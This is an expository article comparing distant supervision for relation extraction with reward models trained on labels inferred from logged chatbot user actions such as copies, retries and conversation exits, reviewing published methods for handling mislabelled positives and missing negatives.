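# Distant supervision for reward models: training on labels inferred from logged user actions

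## Distant supervision and reward models: the two procedures

Distant supervision trains a classifier on labels that a fixed rule derives from a record made for another purpose. It is a form of weak supervision, the family of methods that train on cheap, error-prone labels from rules, databases or other models. Researchers in language processing developed it for relation extraction, the task of detecting whether a text states a given relation between two named things, and they have studied the errors it causes for well over a decade. Companies that run chatbots now do something similar with reward models, the models that score a chatbot's responses. Their record is a log of whether users copied a response, put a heart on it, asked for another version or wrote back. How much of the research on relation extraction applies to reward models depends on how closely the two procedures match.

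### Labelling sentences from a database

*An Overview of Distant Supervision for Relation Extraction* (Hogan, 2022) illustrates relation extraction with a sentence from Noam Chomsky's Wikipedia page saying that he was born in Philadelphia. A relation extractor has to turn that sentence into the triple (Noam Chomsky, *born in*, Philadelphia). The ordinary way to build an extractor is to pay people to mark entities and relations in a set of documents, then train a classifier on their labels. This is slow and expensive. A standard pair of hand-labelled collections from 2003 and 2004 covered just over a thousand documents and 16,771 relation instances. Classifiers trained on such data also tend to work well only on the kind of text it came from.

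In *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009) took their labels from Freebase instead of from annotators. Freebase was a free online database of facts that drew on Wikipedia's tables, several specialist databases and edits by users. The procedure has five steps.

1. Take a database of facts. The 2008 export of Freebase held 116 million instances of 7,300 relations. Mintz and colleagues filtered it and kept the largest relations, which left 1.8 million instances of 102 relations connecting 940,000 entities.
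2. Find the sentences that name both entities of a pair in the database. A program that recognises names of people, places and organisations does this over the whole of the text.
3. Label each of those sentences with the relation that the database lists for the pair. If the database holds Chomsky's birthplace, every sentence that names Chomsky and Philadelphia becomes a training example of *born in*. Nobody reads the sentence.
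4. Draw negative examples from entity pairs that appear in no Freebase relation. Mintz and colleagues used a random 1% of such pairs.
5. Train a classifier. Theirs was a logistic regression over many classes. Its inputs were the words between and around the two entities, their parts of speech and the grammatical path that connects the entities, and its output was a relation with a confidence score.

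Step 3 introduces most of the risk. Mintz and colleagues assumed that a sentence naming a related pair "might express" the relation, but the labelling treats every such sentence as expressing it, which is how Hogan states the assumption. In Hogan's example, a sentence saying that Chomsky presented in Philadelphia gets the label *born in*. This is a false positive, an item labelled with a relation it does not express. Step 4 produces the opposite error, because some pairs that are missing from Freebase are in fact related. Mintz and colleagues acknowledged these false negatives and expected them to have only a small effect on average.

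To limit the effect of bad labels, they relied mainly on merging the features of all the sentences that named an entity pair, then classifying the pair rather than each sentence. For example, one sentence might mention Steven Spielberg's film *Saving Private Ryan*, which leaves open whether he was its director, writer or producer. Another might say that he directed *Saving Private Ryan* without mentioning that it is a film, which could be read as meaning that he runs a company. Together, the two sentences leave little doubt that he directed the film.

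Mintz and colleagues trained on 800,000 Wikipedia articles and tested on 400,000 others, counting only facts that were not already in their training data. The system extracted 10,000 instances with a precision (the share that were correct) of 67.6%. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, checked samples from the ten most frequent relations, and precision varied widely. Among the top 1,000 extractions for each relation, using all features, it was 0.91 for a person's place of birth, 0.46 for the director of a film and 0.42 for the seat of a US county.

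These figures describe the classifier's most confident output, not the quality of the labels. Hogan cites a 2021 manual check by Gao and colleagues that found as many as 53% of the labels in distantly supervised data were incorrect. A classifier can be more accurate than its labels if the errors cancel out over many examples, which depends on the kind of errors.

The idea dates from 1999, when Mark Craven and Johan Kumlien published *Constructing biological knowledge bases by extracting information from text sources*. They used pairs of proteins and cell locations from a yeast protein database to label sentences in journal abstracts, and called the result weakly labelled data. In 2009, Mintz and colleagues named the method "distant supervision" and used a general-purpose database to apply it at a larger scale.

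### Scoring responses

A reward model assigns a score to a response. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction, which adds a small linear layer to a language model to turn its final internal state into a single number. The input is the conversation so far and a candidate response. Developers can generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score, or they can use reinforcement learning to adjust the policy (the language model that produces the responses) so that its responses score higher. Either way, errors in the scores affect what users read.

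In the standard recipe the scores come from human comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links that choice to the scores. For a prompt x, responses y₁ and y₂, and a score r(x, y),

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give each response an even chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point gives the leader a chance of about 73%. Training minimises the loss −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ), where y_c is the response the annotator chose and y_r is the one they rejected. Lambert points out that only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Since both responses answer the same prompt, any effect of the prompt alone cancels out.

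A log seldom contains two responses to one prompt with a verdict between them. Usually it contains one response and whatever the user did next. Developers therefore label each response separately, with Y = 1 if the user performed some chosen action and Y = 0 otherwise, and train with binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[ Y log p(x, y) + (1 − Y) log(1 − p(x, y)) ].

Here σ converts the score into a probability, p(x, y), which estimates how likely the action is. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) use both losses for Meta's chat characters in *CharacterFlywheel*. They train a preference model on annotators' choices with the Bradley-Terry loss, and a set of smaller models on user signals with binary cross-entropy. The preference model supplies the main part of the reward, because they found the signal data noisy even after extensive filtering. Other developers have trained reward models directly on what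 users did, including Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) at Chai Research, in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, and Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta, in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*.

Because the new loss takes one response at a time, the influence of the prompt no longer cancels. If users copy spreadsheet formulas far more often than words of comfort, a model that predicts copying will score the formulas higher, regardless of the quality of either. This may do no harm if the model only ranks responses to the same prompt. It does harm when someone compares scores across prompts, or when responses to a single prompt differ in how suited they are to copying.

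Binary cross-entropy is already used to train the outcome reward models that Lambert describes, where each solution is labelled right or wrong by checking its answer. With logged user actions, the label comes from a rule about behaviour, and this rule makes the procedure a case of distant supervision.

### The judgement and the logged label

Consider a chat interface with a copy button under each response. Let Y* be the judgement: the verdict that a person would give on the response after considering it, 1 for good and 0 for bad. Let Y be the logged label, 1 if the user copied the response and 0 if not. Developers want Y* and observe Y. The symbols come from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, whose Y* is the user's underlying preference, a somewhat looser notion than a considered verdict. They add a variable T, which is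 1 if the user is inclined to act and 0 otherwise, and connect the three by

Y = Y* · T.

A copy then requires both a good response and a user inclined to copy. The other three combinations all give Y = 0 and are identical in the log: a bad response shown to a user inclined to copy, a good response shown to a user who had no use for a copy, and a bad response shown to a user who would not have copied anything.

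It follows that a reward model trained on copies, however much data it gets, approaches

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y* = 1 | X) · P(T = 1 | Y* = 1, X),

where X stands for the prompt and response together. The second factor is the action propensity, the probability that a user who likes a response performs the logged action. To take invented numbers, if 80% of users would judge a response good and a quarter of those would copy it, the model learns 0.20. Dividing by the propensity would recover the 0.80, but the propensity is not in the log, since the log has no entry for users who liked a response and left it where it was.

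The equation Y = Y* · T also assumes that users never copy a bad response. Real users can copy a wrong answer to check it elsewhere or to show a colleague how wrong it is, and then Y = 1 while Y* = 0. The equation is therefore best treated as one model of how the two labels relate, useful for studying missing positives but unable to represent false positives.

With this notation the two procedures line up as follows.

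| | Relation extraction | Reward model from a log |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Database of facts | Log of user actions |
| Link between record and text | Entity pair | Conversation |
| Item that receives the label | Sentence | Response |
| What the label stands for | Relation | Judgement (Y*) |
| Rule for positives | The database lists the pair | The user copied the response |
| Source of negatives | Pairs not in the database | Responses without a copy |

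The two procedures match less closely in some rows than in others. A well-known entity pair turns up in many sentences, which made pooling possible, whereas a chatbot typically shows a given response to one user, once. A Freebase entry states the relation, so the only doubt is whether a particular sentence repeats it. When a user copies a response, by contrast, someone has to decide what that action means before it can serve as a label.

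### Which signals count

Bare actions are the closest counterpart to a database entry. Users copy, retry, reply or react for their own reasons, and a rule later converts the action into a label. The rule may involve arbitrary choices. For example, Nie and colleagues count a reply towards the signal "continue" only if the user sends it within ten minutes.

Volunteered ratings are a borderline case. A thumbs-down is an explicit negative judgment, which a log of copies lacks. But users leave most responses unrated, and a developer who enters those as zeros is again inferring labels from the absence of an action. Ratings therefore belong with the logged labels, even though users intend them as evaluations.

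Follow-up messages carry more information, but a person or a model has to read them. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had a language model classify them. About 82% conveyed no explicit feedback on the previous response, 17% were negative and 1% positive. To build their training set, they had the model sort messages into five levels of satisfaction, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and discarded most of the neutral ones. This left 186,000 labelled responses. Their method avoids treating a lack of feedback as negative feedback, but it relies more heavily on the users who do comment. It also adds a new source of error, because the classifying model can misread a message.

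*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a coding assistant, with the language model Qwen-Plus as the judge. The judge marks whether the user's reply was negative and, in a separate field, whether the user was being reasonable. This is in effect an attempt to record Y alongside something closer to Y*, although the second entry is only the model's assessment of the user's opinion. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also prompts a language model to find feedback in follow-up messages, and uses what the user complained about as well as whether they complained. In all of these cases, the label still comes from applying a fixed rule, in the form of a large model, to a record that users made for another purpose.

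### The assumptions

Seven assumptions connect the logged label to the judgement. Few developers would defend all of them as literally true, so it matters how far each can fail before the reward model becomes misleading.

1. The action refers to this response. In relation extraction, the sentence that names the pair is about the relation. In a log, the label on a response reflects that response and not an earlier one, the topic, or the conversation as a whole. A copy is fairly safe in this respect because the button belongs to one response. A decision to go on chatting is much less so.

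2. Silence means a bad response, or Y* = 0 whenever Y = 0. The counterpart is the treatment of pairs missing from Freebase as unrelated.

3. The log represents the cases to be judged. The prompts, responses and users behind the labels resemble those that the reward model will meet later. Mintz and colleagues had favourable conditions here, since Freebase took much of its content from Wikipedia's tables and they applied it to Wikipedia's text.

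4. Errors are random. Among responses with the same judgement, the chance of a wrong label does not depend on the content: P(Y ≠ Y* | Y*, X) = P(Y ≠ Y* | Y*). Where this is false, the errors are instance-dependent noise, and a model can learn them as though they were part of quality.

5. Signals err independently. Given the judgement, a mistake in one signal makes a mistake in another no more likely: P(Y₁, Y₂ | Y*) = P(Y₁ | Y*) · P(Y₂ | Y*). Anyone who combines copies with hearts in the hope that the errors will cancel relies on this. Mintz and colleagues had a related hope for their features, expecting that a large enough number of them would make up for the bad ones.

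6. The action expresses a judgement. Users copy, reply or react because they think the response is good, and not from habit, curiosity or amusement. Irvine and colleagues, for instance, consider it reasonable to expect that a user who finds a response interesting will continue the conversation. Even if that is right, being interesting and being good on reflection can come apart.

7. The source of labels does not react to training. Freebase stayed as it was while Mintz and colleagues trained their classifier on an export of it. A reward model, by contrast, serves to change the policy. The new policy writes different responses, users act on those, and the relation between Y and Y* that held in the old log may no longer hold.

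### What it takes for an assumption to be inherited

The claim that reward models inherit an assumption from distant supervision should mean more than that the two methods resemble each other, since resemblances are easy to find between methods that use noisy labels. Three tests make the claim more specific. First, the assumption should have the same form in both settings, so that replacing "sentence" with "response" and "relation" with "judgement" turns one version into the other. Second, it should fail in the same way, with errors that have a similar cause and push the classifier in the same direction. Third, a method that reduced the damage from these errors in relation extraction should also reduce it on logs, using the information that logs contain.

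The assumption about silence shows why one test is not enough. It easily passes the first test, which concerns its form. Smirnova, Audiffren and Cudré-Mauroux note in *Distant Supervision from Knowledge Graphs* that two entities may be related even though the database has no relation for them, and Wang and colleagues likewise note that satisfied users may copy nothing. The second test is harder, because the damage depends on how many positives are hidden among the presumed negatives. In the test text of Mintz and colleagues, 98.7% of entity pairs had none of the 102 relations according to Freebase. Even allowing for gaps in the database, a pair picked at random from that 98.7% was very probably unrelated. There is no comparable reason to think that an uncopied response was probably bad, since many of a decent chatbot's uncopied responses will be good.

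The third test can fail for a more practical reason, which is a lack of repeated evidence. Pooling helped Mintz and colleagues because several sentences could give evidence about a single fact. When one user saw a response once, there is nothing to pool, so a repair that needs repeated evidence has to use something else, perhaps similar responses or the later turns of the conversation. Using similar responses assumes that they deserve similar judgements, and using later turns assumes that they are still about the response in question.

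## Matching an action to the response it concerns

The first assumption is that the action refers to the response that gets the label. In relation extraction, the corresponding assumption is that every sentence naming a related pair of entities expresses their relation. For reward models, the assumption is weakest when the action is leaving the conversation, because many responses came before the exit and the log does not show which of them, if any, contributed to it.

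### Every sentence that names the pair

Riedel, Yao and McCallum (2010), in *Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text*, measured how often the assumption is false. For each of three common Freebase relations, they sampled and read 100 sentences from Wikipedia and 100 from the New York Times, each naming a pair that Freebase lists as related. The table gives the share of sentences that did not express the relation.

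| Relation | New York Times | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 38% | 20% |
| Place of birth | 35% | 20% |
| Contains (one place within another) | 20% | 10% |

The error rates for the newspaper labels average 31%. Surdeanu, Tibshirani and colleagues (2012), in *Multi-instance Multi-label Learning for Relation Extraction*, quote this as "up to 31%", but it is a mean, and the rate for nationality was higher. For Wikipedia, Riedel and his co-authors give an average of about 13%, although their three figures average nearly 17%. On either figure, the newspaper labels were wrong about twice as often as the Wikipedia labels.

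Encyclopedias and newspapers mention a person and a country together for different reasons. An encyclopedia article about a person usually mentions their nationality. A newspaper names a person and a country together because something happened there, and its readers rarely need to know that the person is a citizen. Mintz and colleagues used Wikipedia, so their task was easier.

These errors can teach a classifier a false pattern. Roger McNamee founded the investment firm Elevation Partners. A newspaper sentence that says so and another that calls him a managing director at the firm both get the label *founded*. Since founders are often directors too, the second kind of sentence appears repeatedly in the training data, and the classifier starts to predict that other managing directors founded their firms.

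Estimates of how common these errors are vary between studies. Hoffmann, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *Knowledge-Based Weak Supervision for Information Extraction of Overlapping Relations*, checked their own samples from the same newspaper. They found that only 12% of the place-of-birth sentences expressed the relation, compared with the 65% implied by the earlier count. For nationality, the figures were 41% and 62%. The samples differed, and the second team may have judged more strictly, so the 31% is best treated as a rough estimate of the error rate.

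### At least one sentence

Riedel and colleagues proposed a weaker assumption: if two entities are related, at least one of the sentences that name them both expresses the relation. Suppose n sentences name a pair, and let zᵢ = 1 if sentence i expresses the relation and 0 if it does not. The two assumptions are then

every sentence: z₁ = z₂ = … = zₙ = 1

at least one: z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ ≥ 1.

Under the weaker version, the label belongs to the group of sentences, and the classifier has to infer which sentences it applies to. This is multi-instance learning, which Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez introduced in 1997 to predict drug activity. Each group is called a bag, which is positive if it contains at least one positive item and negative otherwise. Negative bags are essential because a pattern common in them cannot be what makes other bags positive.

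During training, the model from Riedel and his co-authors tries different values of zᵢ. For a related pair, an assignment gains a point if it marks at least one sentence as expressing the relation, and loses a point if it marks none. For an unrelated pair, it loses a point for every sentence it marks. The model can therefore leave the managing-director sentence unmarked without losing a point, as long as it marks the one about founding.

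They trained on Times articles from 2005 and 2006, and two annotators checked the 1,000 most confident extractions from 2007. Precision was 91% under the weaker assumption and 87% under the original one. For *founded*, precision among the top 100 extractions rose from 45% to 72%. They also trained the same elaborate model under the original assumption, and it did much worse than the simple baseline in this check. The improvement therefore came from the weaker assumption, not from the more elaborate model.

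Their model allowed only one relation per pair, but a pair can have several, as when Steve Jobs both founded Apple and ran it. Hoffmann and colleagues found that 18.3% of the Freebase facts matched to 2007 articles overlapped in this way. Their system, MultiR, gives each sentence one relation or none, and predicts a relation for the pair exactly when at least one sentence has it. If the predicted facts disagree with Freebase, training looks for the most plausible assignment of relations to sentences that agrees with Freebase, and shifts the weights towards it.

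MultiR raised the highest recall (the share of known facts that a system finds) from 20% to 25% with little loss of precision. On individual sentences it reached 72.4% precision and 51.9% recall, for an F1 score (their harmonic mean) of 60.5%. Splitting overlapping facts into separate training examples, so that one sentence could carry conflicting labels, lowered F1 to 40.3%.

Surdeanu and colleagues added a classifier for each relation, trained on the labels of all the sentences in a group. These classifiers can learn that some relations occur together and others exclude each other. For instance, they learned that a place cannot be both inside another place and around it, which removed a false prediction about Mexico City and Mexico. At equal recall, the system's precision was 2 to 15 points higher than the 2010 model's.

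However, the same team also built a stronger version of the original method, which kept the every-sentence assumption but classified the sentences separately and combined the predictions at the end. The best F1 was only about one point higher than this baseline's on the newspaper data and three points higher on a second collection. Much of the benefit of having several sentences can apparently be gained at prediction time, without correcting the training labels.

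### Choosing and weighting sentences

Neural networks made it possible to learn the features as well as the choice of sentence. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Distant Supervision for Relation Extraction via Piecewise Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained on one sentence per group, the one to which the network currently gives the highest probability of the listed relation r:

j* = argmaxⱼ p(r | xⱼ), loss = −log p(r | xⱼ*).

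In a hand check of the top 100, 200 and 500 extractions, average precision was 0.783, compared with 0.737 for the system of Surdeanu and colleagues, 0.720 for MultiR and 0.676 for the original method. Part of the gain came from the network itself. Even without group learning, the network slightly outperformed a plainer network with group learning over most of the recall range.

Training on one sentence wastes the others. In 2016, Lin, Shen and colleagues, in *Neural Relation Extraction with Selective Attention over Instances*, kept them all and gave each a weight. If xᵢ is the network's representation of sentence i and eᵢ measures how well it matches the relation, the group's representation is

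s = Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ).

Setting one weight to 1 and the rest to 0 gives the method of Zeng and colleagues. Equal weights give an average, which performed about as well as choosing a single sentence because it includes more good sentences but also more bad ones. The learned weights performed better than both at every level of recall.

All of this requires more than one sentence to choose between. The weights add up to 1, so a lone sentence always gets a weight of 1, however badly it fits. Riedel and his co-authors had already pointed out that the two assumptions are the same when there is only one sentence. Li, Long and colleagues (2020) report in *Self-Attention Enhanced Selective Gate with Entity-Aware Embedding for Distantly Supervised Relation Extraction* that up to 80% of the groups in the newspaper training data hold a single sentence. They read 100 of these and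 found 35 wrongly labelled.

A larger group may also contain no correct sentence. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-relation Cross-bag Attention for Distantly-supervised Relation Extraction*, note that for many related pairs, no sentence in the collection states the relation, even though the database records it. *Distant Supervision Relation Extraction with Intra-Bag and Inter-Bag Attentions* (2019) calls this the noisy bag problem. Both papers address it by combining several groups that share a relation and giving less weight to the ones that fit it poorly.

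Li and colleagues instead used a gate, a separate value between 0 and 1 for each sentence. Because the values need not add up to 1, even a lone sentence can get a value close to 0. In mean precision over the top 100, 200 and 300 extractions, the weighting method of Lin and colleagues scored 72.2%, comparison between groups 84.8%, and the gated system 89.3%. With only the gate removed, the system scored 87.7%, so other changes to the network account for most of its gain over the other two methods. The gate contributed more when the test used one sentence per pair, where removing it lowered the score by about four points.

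### Labels from the end of a conversation

Irvine and colleagues at Chai Research had a similar problem matching user actions to responses on the company's app, where people chat with chatbot characters. Their training data held 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot response, so a conversation with ten responses supplied ten entries. Each entry included how many more messages the user sent after that response, whether they asked for another version of it, and any star rating they gave.

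One labelling rule counts a response as engaging (Y = 1) if the user sent at least K more messages after it, so the last K responses in a conversation get Y = 0. Another rule, based on retries, gives a response 0 if the user asked for a new version and 1 otherwise.

With K = 4, the length rule directly parallels the every-sentence assumption, because a single exit gives the same label to all four responses before it. With K = 1, the rule labels only the last response. This is a more cautious assumption about how many responses were involved, but it uses no more information about which response the exit concerned.

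The reward models were versions of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and were trained to predict these labels from the recent conversation. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, further trained on novels and other literature. Its weights stayed fixed. For each turn it wrote N candidate responses, usually four, and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest.

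Chai tested the reward models by randomly assigning live users to the chatbot with or without a reward model. Most tests compared mean conversation length over at least twelve hours. Chai excluded conversations of more than 100 messages from the mean, because a few very long ones would have made it unstable. It then ran thirty-day tests of the more promising models, with at least 10,000 new users in each group, to measure retention, the share of users who were active on a given day after their first conversation.

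Conversation length rose by up to 70%, and retention by more than 30%. The paper's abstract links the two figures, but they come from different tests. In the thirty-day comparison, the reward model with the best retention lengthened conversations by only 16.8% relative to having no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
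| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

The length label naturally did best on length. In a separate comparison with 12 million training examples, it raised conversation length by 50.9%, and the retry label by 20.6%. On retention the order was reversed. A retry identifies one response and an exit does not, so better attribution may be part of the explanation. The two actions also express different things, however, and the experiment cannot separate these causes. (Whether a longer conversation is a better one is a further question.)

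Between 62,000 and 24 million examples, each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in length. This is consistent with many exits being irrelevant to the response before them but averaging out over a large log. Irvine and colleagues also tried K = 1, 2, 4 and 8, and found that K = 2 improved on K = 1 but higher values brought no further benefit.

### A ten-turn example

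Suppose a commuter chats with one of these characters while waiting for her train. She sends ten messages and gets ten responses, and she presses the retry button on the third. Then her train arrives and she puts her phone away. On reflection, she would call the third response bad and the other nine good. For simplicity, the replacement for the third response does not count as an extra response.

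| Response | Judgement (Y*) | Label, K = 1 | Label, K = 4 | Retry label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4–6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7–9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With K = 1, two of the ten labels are wrong. The third response gets a 1 because she went on talking, and the tenth gets a 0 because of the train. With K = 4, five are wrong. The retry labels are all correct, but only because she used the button on the third response, the only one she disliked. If she had put up with that response, it would have had a 1 in every column.

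If she had instead left because the last four responses were dull, K = 4 would have been better. The log would look the same in both cases, with nine more messages after the first response and none after the tenth.

Large values of K also fit poorly with how long people chat. On one day in October 2022, half of the conversations on the app had ten messages or fewer. These conversations contain at most ten responses, or about five if the count includes the user's messages as well, so with K = 8, most or all of their responses get a 0. Another 1.2% of conversations had more than 500 messages. All but the last few responses in those get a 1, even those the user merely tolerated.

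### Exits without a cause in the conversation

How much damage do arriving trains do? Let h be the probability that something outside the conversation ends it after a given response, and let q(x) be the probability that response x makes the user leave when nothing else does. With K = 1, the response gets a positive label if neither happens:

P(Y = 1 | x) = (1 − h)(1 − q(x)).

If h is the same for all responses, trains lower every score by the same factor and the ranking stays correct. In an invented example where h = 0.10, a good response with q = 0.02 would score 0.88 and a poor one with q = 0.12 would score 0.79. The labels contain many errors, but with enough data the reward model still scores the better response higher.

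With K = 4, a response gets a 1 only if the conversation survives that response and the next three:

P(Yᵢ = 1) = (1 − h)⁴ (1 − qᵢ)(1 − qᵢ₊₁)(1 − qᵢ₊₂)(1 − qᵢ₊₃).

If each of the later responses has q = 0.05, the same two responses score about 0.55 and 0.50. The gap shrinks from 9 points to less than 6, and the label depends partly on the later responses. In return, K = 4 can detect a response that causes an exit two or three turns later, which this simple model leaves out. Chai's finding that K = 2 worked best is consistent with this trade-off.

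The reassuring part of this argument requires h to be constant, but it was not constant on the app. Users who did not pay could send only 70 messages a day, and the distribution of conversation lengths has a spike at 70. The pricing plan caused those exits, yet the length rule gives a 0 to whatever the chatbot had just written. Slower responses also shortened conversations. Mean conversation length fell by 3.01% when Irvine and colleagues delayed responses by one second, and by 6.10% when they delayed them by two. Because they added the delay themselves, this is direct evidence that something other than the wording of a response can end a conversation. If some kinds of response take longer to generate, they will get more zeros for that reason alone.

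The repair from relation extraction would be to treat the last K responses as a group and assume that at least one of them caused the exit. Whole conversations cannot serve as the groups, since every conversation ends and there would be no negative ones. Short runs of responses can, because the user leaves after some and writes again after others. If the responses act independently, the probability of an exit within the run is

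P(exit) = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_K).

Surdeanu and colleagues rank extracted facts with a formula of this form, called noisy-or, which combines the evidence from several sentences. Applying the formula to exits would let the reward model assign most of the responsibility for an exit to one response instead of marking all K responses as bad. Irvine and colleagues did not try this and trained on the fixed labels.

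For the commuter, though, even the weaker assumption is false. No response caused her exit, just as no article may state a fact that Freebase contains. A method that must choose a culprit will then choose the response that most resembles those before other exits. If the model has already learned to associate short replies with exits, say, it will attribute the train's arrival to a short reply and strengthen a connection that may have been accidental to begin with. The formula therefore needs a term for outside causes:

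P(exit) = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_K).

This allows for the possibility that no item in the group explains the label, as does Li and colleagues' gate when the group is a single sentence. Both rely on patterns across many groups to identify items that explain their labels poorly. This kind of approach is more promising for chat logs, because each exit happens only once.

Estimating h is harder than estimating the corresponding error in relation extraction. Anyone can read a sentence and decide whether it states where a person was born, and the 31% and the 35 in 100 came from judgments of this kind. But a transcript seldom shows that a user left because their train arrived. The log does give an upper bound. The exit rate after response x is h + (1 − h)q(x), which is never below h, so if h is constant, it cannot exceed the lowest exit rate for any type of response. To narrow the estimate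 further, a developer would need information from outside the labels, such as a sample of users' reasons for stopping, or a count of how many came back an hour later and picked up the same conversation.

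## Missing positives and the meaning of silence

Exits and retries are user actions, but for most responses the log contains no action. A labelling rule that treats copies as positives labels these responses Y = 0. The rule relies on the closed-world assumption, which holds that whatever a record does not list is false. This assumption works well for a railway timetable, where an unlisted train probably does not run, but badly for a database of birthplaces, where a person with no birthplace listed was still born somewhere.

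### Facts that Freebase lacked

Min, Grishman and colleagues (2013) found in *Distant Supervision for Relation Extraction with an Incomplete Knowledge Base* that Freebase had no place of birth for 93.8% of the people in it, no nationality for 78.5% and no parents for 98.8%. If a newspaper reports where one of these people was born, the closed-world assumption makes that sentence a negative example of *born in*.

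Most pairs of names in a newspaper have no relation worth recording, so these gaps do not show how many training labels are wrong. To estimate this, Min and colleagues took 200 groups of sentences with no Freebase relation from each of two standard collections and read them. In the newspaper collection of Riedel and colleagues, 8.5% of the groups stated one of the target relations. In a larger collection from Surdeanu and colleagues, 11.5% did.

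Those rates produce many false negatives because unlabelled groups outnumbered positive groups by 134 to 1 in the first collection and 37 to 1 in the second. For every positive group, there were about 11 false negatives in the first collection and 4 in the second. The first estimate rests on only 17 groups, and sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 7 to 18. Even at the low end, a classifier would be trained to treat a large number of related pairs as unrelated.

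Xu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2013), in *Filling Knowledge Base Gaps for Distant Supervision of Relation Extraction*, did a similar count for single sentences. They read 1,834 sentences from the New York Times that each named two entities, and found that 133 expressed one of 50 common relations. Freebase lacked the facts in 101 of these. The relation linking people to their employers was one of Freebase's most complete, but it still lacked the facts in 6 of 27 sentences that called someone an executive of an organisation.

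In this sample, the closed-world assumption correctly labelled about 94% of the sentences it marked as negative but mislabelled three quarters of the sentences that expressed a relation. Both figures are possible because relations are rare in newspaper text.

### Repairing the negatives

Before 2013, researchers usually dealt with false negatives by discarding most of the negatives. Keeping a random 10% of the unlabelled groups in the newspaper collection cuts the false negatives from about 11 per positive to about one. But the share of negatives that are false stays at 8.5%, because random sampling removes true and false negatives at the same rate.

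Min and colleagues instead added a hidden variable for whether a pair is related. Every pair in Freebase counts as related, while a pair outside it may or may not be. Training alternates between two steps. The first relabels as positive the unlabelled pairs that look most like positives, until positives make up a preset share, and the second retrains the classifier on the revised labels. The new system had higher precision than three earlier ones at almost every level of recall, but it needed the preset share, which Min and colleagues chose using a set of hand-checked answers.

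Xu and colleagues filled the gaps in the database before training. They built a simple search model that scored sentences by the words around the two entities, and added a pair if its sentences scored above 0.5 on average. They then trained MultiR, the system of Hoffmann and colleagues, on the enlarged database. Recall rose from 47.7% to 61.2% while precision stayed at about 93%. To train the search model, they used only the more trustworthy negatives. For *employer*, for instance, they counted a sentence as a negative only if Freebase listed a different employer for that person, and drew no conclusion if it listed none.

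This idea could carry over to logs. If someone who copies several responses a day doesn't copy one, that is better evidence against the response than if someone who has never used the copy button doesn't copy it. It is still weak evidence if the frequent copier only copies code.

*Modeling Missing Data in Distant Supervision for Information Extraction* (Ritter, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2013) made the treatment of missing facts depend on the entities involved. MultiR required the facts it found in the text to match Freebase exactly. The paper replaced this requirement with two penalties, one for extracting a fact that Freebase lacks and one for failing to find a Freebase fact in the text. On hand-labelled sentences, this increased the area under the precision-recall curve, a summary of accuracy across all confidence thresholds, by 17% over MultiR.

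They then varied the penalties. Freebase covered Barack Obama thoroughly, so an unlisted fact about him was probably an extraction error. It had little on Donald Parry, a 1980s rugby league player, so an unlisted fact about Parry was more believable. The penalty for extracting an unlisted fact therefore grew with the number of times the less covered of the fact's two entities appeared in Freebase. Together with a similar adjustment for each relation, this raised the gain from 17% to 27%. Min and colleagues, by contrast, gave every true relation the same even chance of being in the database.

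Gaps also distort evaluation when the test labels come from the same database. Ritter and colleagues' system roughly doubled MultiR's recall on such a test but generally had lower precision, partly because correct facts missing from Freebase counted as errors. In *Knowing False Negatives*, Hao, Yu and Hu (2021) used a neural network to find 6,468 test sentences that had no relation according to Freebase but appeared to express one. Removing them raised their system's area under the curve from 45.5 to 54.6, whereas removing the same number at random added only 0.4. Some of that increase was inevitable, since the network picked sentences where a similar classifier was likely to disagree with the labels. But its choices were not arbitrary, since annotators who checked 500 of the most confidently relabelled training sentences agreed with 87% of the new labels.

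### A stricter labelling rule

If silence is hard to interpret, a developer might at least make sure that the positives are right. Christodoulopoulos and Mittal (2018), in *Simple Large-scale Relation Extraction from Unstructured Text*, did this for the database behind Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. They started with an existing labelling method that matched phrases in a sentence to any entity of that name. In a sentence about a man whose studies resumed "at the end of the war", the method matched "end" to *cause of death* and produced the label that the Second World War is an instance of a cause of death.

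Their replacement considered only the main subject of a Wikipedia page and the entities the database linked directly to it. They checked 1,000 labelled examples by hand. The old method had produced 67% false positives and 3% false negatives, while the new one produced 1% false positives and 39% false negatives. These percentages are shares of all examples, so the total error fell from 70% to 40%, nearly all of it false negatives.

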